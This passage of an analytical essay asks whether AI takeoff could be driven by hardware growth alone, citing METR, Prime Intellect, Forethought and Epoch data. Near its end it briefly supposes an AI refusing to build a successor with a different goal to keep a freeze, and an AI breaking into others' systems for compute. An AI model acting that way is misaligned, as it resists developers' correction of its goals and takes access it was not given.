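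METR then had agents based on six models start from a record of about 86 seconds, spending up to $10,000 on each over as long as five days. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real improvements of only about 1.5% and 1%. They kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending added about the same amount.

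To see how such a curve meets the human one, suppose an agent improves the program by 0.5% with its first $500 and by another 0.3 percentage points each time its budget doubles.

| Total spending | Agent's improvement | People's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| $4,000 | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The agent and human curves cross at about $3,300. A buyer who could use both would do better to switch to people much earlier, at about $1,100, because each additional dollar after that achieves more when spent on human work. Running the agent again from the start wouldn't necessarily double the gain. METR suggests that an agent may find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run would mostly find the same ones.

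The exact horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120 if people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if each 1% cost $10,000. The comparison includes the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, but leaves out the contributors' much smaller spending on chips. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not greatly change the horizon or the largest improvement the agents reached.

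Some of the improvements were also poor. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes improved the score but were too closely fitted to this test to be useful elsewhere.

Earlier models showed the same pattern of early gains and later slowing. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

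### More days or a better model

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, makes it possible to compare the effect of running longer with the effect of using a better model. The company ran 153 attempts with 18 models on another version of the NanoGPT contest, where the aim is to reach the standard in as few training steps as possible. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table shows how some of the best runs progressed.

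| Model | Steps saved in first day | Steps saved afterwards | Length of run | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 284 | 8.7 days | 2,726 |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 125 | 2.9 days | 2,920 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 195 | 3.6 days | 2,930 |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 162 | 3.0 days | 3,018 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 118 | 6.1 days | 3,042 |
| Sonnet 5 | 170 | 15 | 2.0 days | 3,105 |

All six slowed down after the first day, but by very different amounts. Fable 5 averaged 37 steps a day for the rest of its run, and GPT-5.6 Sol only 23. Opus 4.8 still averaged 81 a day over its second and third days. These later gains may be higher than typical, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one.

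Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in one day, 32 steps better than GPT-5.6 Sol's result after six days and 8 steps better than Opus 4.8's after three. These leads are too small to rank the results, since two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. But it is reasonably clear that Fable 5 did about as well in one day as the other two models did in several. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 improved the first-day result by 135 steps, which is most of what Opus 4.8 gained from two more days.

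Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared runs with the same number of experiments or the same amount of generated text, so their advantage did not come only from doing more work in a day. The agents mostly found similar ideas, but the stronger models repeated borderline experiments, returned to failed ideas after other parts of the program had changed, and removed additions that no longer helped. Late in its run, Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that had each done harm alone, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Longer thinking seems to have mattered less, since different settings for reasoning effort often gave similar results in a few trials with models such as Fable 5.

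### What a better model changes about the returns

When a model makes repeated attempts at a problem, improving the model often has the same effect as multiplying the computing. If a better model raises p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from 0.1% to 1%, a hundred attempts do what previously took a thousand. Brown and colleagues found that, for models from the same family, the share of problems solved rose with the number of attempts along curves of similar shape, but stronger models needed fewer attempts to reach any given share. More computing can also make up for a weaker model, sometimes at a lower price. In their 2024 tests, five attempts by the cheap DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 26.7% and cost more than four times as much as the five together.

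The multiplier can grow with the budget, as it did between Stockfish 14 and 17. In an earlier experiment by Braun, a small network trailed its larger teacher by 176 points when both had 25 searches per move and by 258 when both had 250, so the larger network gained more from the extra searches. If AI models behave the same way, an unchanged battery AI would need a growing multiple of its successor's computing to keep up on harder problems.

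Newer models also keep benefiting from extra spending for longer. In METR's test, extra spending on GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no lasting gains, while later models' results were still improving after thousands of dollars. METR expects that agents' returns on extra spending will at some point stop shrinking faster than people's. Agents could then be more cost-effective than people at any budget.

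If the model stays the same, more computing should keep helping longest on problems that the model has some chance of solving and whose solutions it can check quickly and reliably. The battery AI could spend months working on software for faster charging if an accurate simulator scored each version in seconds. It would gain much less from proposing a thousand electrolytes if it had no good way to rank them and each needed a year of ageing tests.

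Even a reliable score that takes little computing doesn't help much if the model rarely has the kind of idea the problem needs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 experiments by agents based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents beat the human baseline by combining and adjusting published methods, but when Prime Intellect allowed only new ideas, the agents failed to improve the program. The 18 models in the later study, some of them much stronger, also produced no fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the contest.

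## Could growth in hardware alone drive a takeoff?

Each doubling of computing power tends to help an unchanged model less than the previous doubling did. A takeoff might still be possible if the doublings came faster and faster. Suppose the developers permanently freeze the battery AI's algorithm and have its copies design chips instead of batteries. Better chips would run more copies, which could then design still better chips.

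### Three feedback loops, and what remains without software

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and use models, and the better models find further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines TSMC uses). In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories.

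| Loop | Main delay | Room for improvement | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 10¹² times | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 10⁶ times | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth | 80% |

The room for improvement is measured in effective compute, and all these estimates are very rough. The software estimate assumes that training the first AI to match the best people will take 100,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses to learn, and that training could then become ten million times more efficient than the brain.

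Keeping the algorithm fixed removes the feedback loop with the shortest delay and the most room for improvement. The other two loops, making better chips and making more of them, could still provide 10¹¹ times as much computing, and capturing all the sun's energy would add another factor of a billion. However, Forethought expects only about a hundredfold improvement from chips of the present kind. The remaining factor of 10,000 in chip efficiency would require getting close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use for each irreversible step.

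A small part of the software loop would continue under the freeze. The battery AI could keep improving speculative decoding and the code that runs a model, because neither changes the model's weights.

Extra computing would also do less for a frozen AI than Forethought's estimates suggest. Forethought equates the remaining room for improvement in chip technology with about two jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but GPT-4 was a new model, whereas the battery AI could only run faster, in more copies or for longer on each problem. At a constant λ of 0.4, 10¹¹ times as many copies would provide about 25,000 times the effective research input. Trammell's ceiling would probably make the real figure much lower.

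The AI must also be capable enough to start the loops. Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research, because chip engineers pass on much of their knowledge in person, their tasks are more varied, and their experiments happen in the physical world. It expects chip production to be automated last, because that requires advanced robots and robotics has progressed slowly. If the developers freeze the battery AI before it can do a chip engineer's job, adding copies may not make up for the missing ability, and the freeze rules out better algorithms that could.

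### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

Human population growth accelerated without better brains. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) note in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that the human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also thought of better ways to farm it. This is some evidence that a frozen AI could also drive accelerating growth, although people vary more than copies do, and the whole process took two thousand years.

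The growth model behind λ and β can show when chips would follow the same pattern. Let A be the quality of the chips, measured as computing per dollar, and N the number of copies working on them. With a frozen algorithm and a fixed budget, chips twice as good run twice as many copies, so N is proportional to A. Replacing N with A in the earlier formula, constant × N^λ / A^β, gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

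Each doubling of A multiplies the research input by 2^λ and the difficulty by 2^β, so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. The table assumes the first doubling takes two years.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 years | 4 years |
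| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 12 years | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 28 years | 84 years |

The top row is the speed explosion that Chalmers described, so his scenario assumes that extra research labour never duplicates work and that chips never get harder to improve. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, progress still accelerates, and 20 doublings would use up the millionfold improvement that Forethought estimates is left in chip technology. Lowering λ to 0.4 makes each doubling take longer than the one before.

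The result also depends on whether better chips make each copy faster or allow more copies to run. A designer who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work, so λ applies only to extra copies. Suppose each doubling of chip quality makes the copies 1.4 times as fast and 1.4 times as numerous. With λ at 0.4, research input would rise by a factor of 2^0.7, the same as if λ were 0.7 and the whole gain went into extra copies. That would turn the slowing case into an accelerating one. But communication between chips limits how fast one copy can run, and faster thinking does not shorten physical experiments.

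### What the record of chip research implies

Davidson and colleagues define r as the number of times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. In the model above, r equals λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

By one estimate, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has recently produced about five doublings of computing per dollar, a ratio called r. AI would supply only the thinking, and if that makes up 60% of the inputs, r falls to about 3. The estimate then doubles to about 6, because better chips also let developers train a more capable model, and drops to about 4, because the easiest improvements come first.

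The frozen battery AI would not benefit from a more capable model. Its r would start at 3, and the same proportional reduction for harder ideas would bring it to 2. β is then half of λ, so if λ is 0.4, β is 0.2 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, as in the table's second row.

This makes the low estimates of λ weaker evidence against a hardware-driven takeoff than they first appear. A forecaster shouldn't combine a λ of 0.4 from one source with a β of 0.5 from another, because together they imply an r of 0.8, far below the historical record for chips. If researchers get in one another's way that much and chips still improved as fast as they did, the difficulty of improving chips can't have risen very quickly.

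There are several reasons to expect less than this in future. Davidson and colleagues lower their estimate further because experts think chips of the present kind are approaching fundamental limits, and a hundredfold improvement is fewer than seven doublings. The adjustment from 5 to 3 also assumes that extra thinking remains useful without more laboratories and test wafers, which chip engineers may need as much as battery chemists need test benches.

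Davidson and colleagues also warn that both hardware loops weaken if extra computing power doesn't produce extra intelligence. Freezing the algorithm makes that more likely, so their estimates of 65% and 80% are probably too high for the battery AI. Those estimates also leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

### Waiting for factories

A new chip design doesn't help until a factory has made enough of the chips. Suppose the first doubling's two years are split evenly between design and factory work, and the factory work takes a year in every later doubling too. Ten doublings with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5 then take about 16 years instead of 12.

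This is somewhat pessimistic, because chip companies can design one generation while factories make the previous one. Forethought notes that a factory can often start on a new chip design without delay, whereas a new ASML machine has to be built and installed first. But designers can only get so far ahead of the factories, since making each generation reveals problems that they have to solve in the next.

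Building more factories depends less on new ideas, because two identical factories make twice as many chips as one. If robots could double the number of factories every three years, the 100,000-fold growth that Forethought thinks possible on Earth would take about 50 years, or 17 years at one doubling a year.

The construction time might shrink. Forethought points out that a fruit fly population, and the total computing in its brains, can double in days, so biology allows very fast replication. It also warns that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run arbitrary programs. Nobody knows how to build chip factories that multiply as flies do, and inventing them may take an idea that a frozen AI can't form.

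### How fast hardware is growing now

Several measures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, show how much of today's progress a frozen AI could share.

| Measure | Change per year | What contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times as much | More chips and better chips |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times as much | The same, plus faster memory and links between chips |
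| Cost of reaching a given benchmark score | 13 times lower | Cheaper computing, better algorithms and competition |

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October 2026 reports that the amount of computing sold is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. That is well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but Epoch found no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown since 2024. If sales keep growing at this rate, chips less than a year old will make up about 60% of all the computing ever sold. A better chip can therefore quickly account for most of the stock, but only while factories keep expanding their output.

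These sales are growing both because chips are improving and because companies are making more of them. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful as in the previous quarter, and most of the increase came from making more chips. One company's quarter may not be typical, but it shows that rapid growth in hardware doesn't require rapid improvement in chips.

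The November figure for agents uses an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index covers memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic. Raw arithmetic grew 2.6-fold over the same year. The rest of the index's growth, a factor of almost 1.8, is also a hardware gain, so the battery AI could use it without changing its weights. With 4.6 times as many copies each year, its effective research input would grow 1.8-fold a year at λ = 0.4 and 2.3-fold at λ = 0.55. That would be a large gain, but money may limit how long it lasts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a projection from June 2026 that, in the third quarter, investment by five of the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations.

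Hardware accounts for much less of the fall in the cost of reaching a given score. Roodman and Bye (2026) write in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost fell 13-fold a year, six times faster than the price of computing. If they are comparing compound rates, computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, halving in price about every 20 months. The remaining factor of about 8.5 a year came from other sources. They write that a $50,000 car whose price fell 13-fold a year would cost $296 after two years. If its price fell only as fast as that of computing, it would cost about $21,000.

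Much of the saving came from new models. In their example from GPQA Diamond, a science exam, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% in January 2025 at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. A developer that had kept o3 would have missed most of this fall in price.

Better algorithms account for only part of the factor of 8.5. A reader of the article pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for some of the price cuts. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies also charge a premium when a level of performance is new and lose it as competitors catch up. Prices fall 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even the slower rate is well above the rate of improvement in computing. However, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Price of Progress* that much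 of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, so the best results have depended on hardware too.

### The one-time gain from existing chips

The strongest reason to expect hardware to drive a sudden takeoff is that a very large stock of chips already exists. Epoch counted computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If a model became good enough to do chip research, its owners could run copies of it on these chips without waiting for a factory to make more.

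*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years' output of chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. The estimate uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest part, from 2025 to 2027. Some of these chips don't exist yet, and others may not be installed in a data centre right away.

Suppose 100,000 people work on chip research and the owners of existing chips start ten million copies, each as good as one of those people. At λ = 0.4, a hundred times as many researchers make progress about six times as fast, so the design work for the first doubling takes about two months instead of a year. The factory still takes a year, so the whole doubling takes 14 months instead of 24. If β is 0.2, ten doublings take about 11 years instead of 16, and factories account for 10 of those 11 years.

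The gain from assigning chips to the copies comes only once, because the owners can't assign the same chips again. After that, the number of copies can grow only as fast as the hardware does. The first jump could still matter a great deal for problems that need only thought, such as mathematics.

A jump of this kind has probably begun. In October 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, while capacity to run agents grows less than fivefold. Much of the increase must therefore come from existing chips, and growth at this rate can't continue for long.

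Freezing the algorithm would itself free up the chips used for training new models. If those were half of a company's chips, the company could run twice as many copies of the battery AI, which would multiply research input by about 1.3 at λ = 0.4.

Most existing AI hardware is already in use, though, and no single company owns it all. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. One government could perhaps redirect a large share of this computing, but an individual AI or company would have to persuade or pay many other owners, or break into their systems.

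Growth beyond that stock would be slower and easier to notice. The chips that Epoch counted in January needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses. Making more chips requires companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, and Forethought expects a takeoff that relies on making them to spread power more widely than one based on software. Such a takeoff would also give governments more time and more places to intervene.

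### What is speeding up progress at Anthropic

METR, the evaluator behind the expenditure horizon, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in late 2026 trying to measure what was driving the company's progress. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

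METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If that guess is right, progress without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

This is evidence that hardware did not cause the recent acceleration, but training compute can still contribute as much to progress as before if it keeps growing at its old rate. The AI help also came partly from running many instances of existing models, which doesn't require better algorithms. But those instances worked on new models, so Anthropic turned the extra labour into better algorithms. If it had frozen its models in October 2025, the same labour could not have produced this improvement.

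The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the effect of AI was separated from other causes.

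The assessment is also relevant to how long the software loop could continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. If software progress does stall, developers will have to rely more on hardware. Forethought describes one such scenario, in which software quickly improves about 1,000-fold and then slows, and the takeoff resumes later as AI improves chips and builds more of them.

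### Why developers would keep changing the algorithm

A cautious AI might refuse to build a successor with a different goal, but the change doesn't hurt its developers if the new goal is closer to what they want. They can also keep the old model and return to it if the new one is less competent.

The developers face goal risk too. But their company gets most of the profit from a successful release and bears only part of the harm from a disastrous one, because the whole world shares that harm. This makes them likely to accept more risk than they would if they bore all the harm themselves.

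Competition makes a freeze expensive. If rivals keep up the 13-fold annual fall in cost while one company gets only the 1.5-fold improvement from computing, that company will pay about 8.5 times as much as they do for the same performance after one year, and about 72 times as much after two. The true gap would be smaller, because part of the 13-fold fall comes from lower profit margins and better serving software, but few companies could survive even a tenfold cost disadvantage.

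A shortage of chips would strengthen this incentive. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that scarce computing may lead AI companies to put more effort into serving models efficiently. They could do some of that without changing the models' weights, but a smaller model that does the same work also frees chips for other uses. Halving the computing each copy needs allows as many extra copies as doubling the number of chips, without having to make more chips.

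The battery AI couldn't enforce a freeze just by refusing to help, because the developers could ask another model or do the work themselves. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

Growth through hardware alone would become much more likely if governments banned the training of more capable models but allowed existing ones to run. A company might also freeze its model because it considered the next one too dangerous. Under either policy, the hardware loops and the spread of copies across existing chips could continue.

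Such a freeze would be hard to maintain, because millions of copies working on chips would probably also learn how to build a better model. If they found improvements as fast as the industry does now, a company that broke the freeze after two years could make two years' worth of improvements to its model within months.
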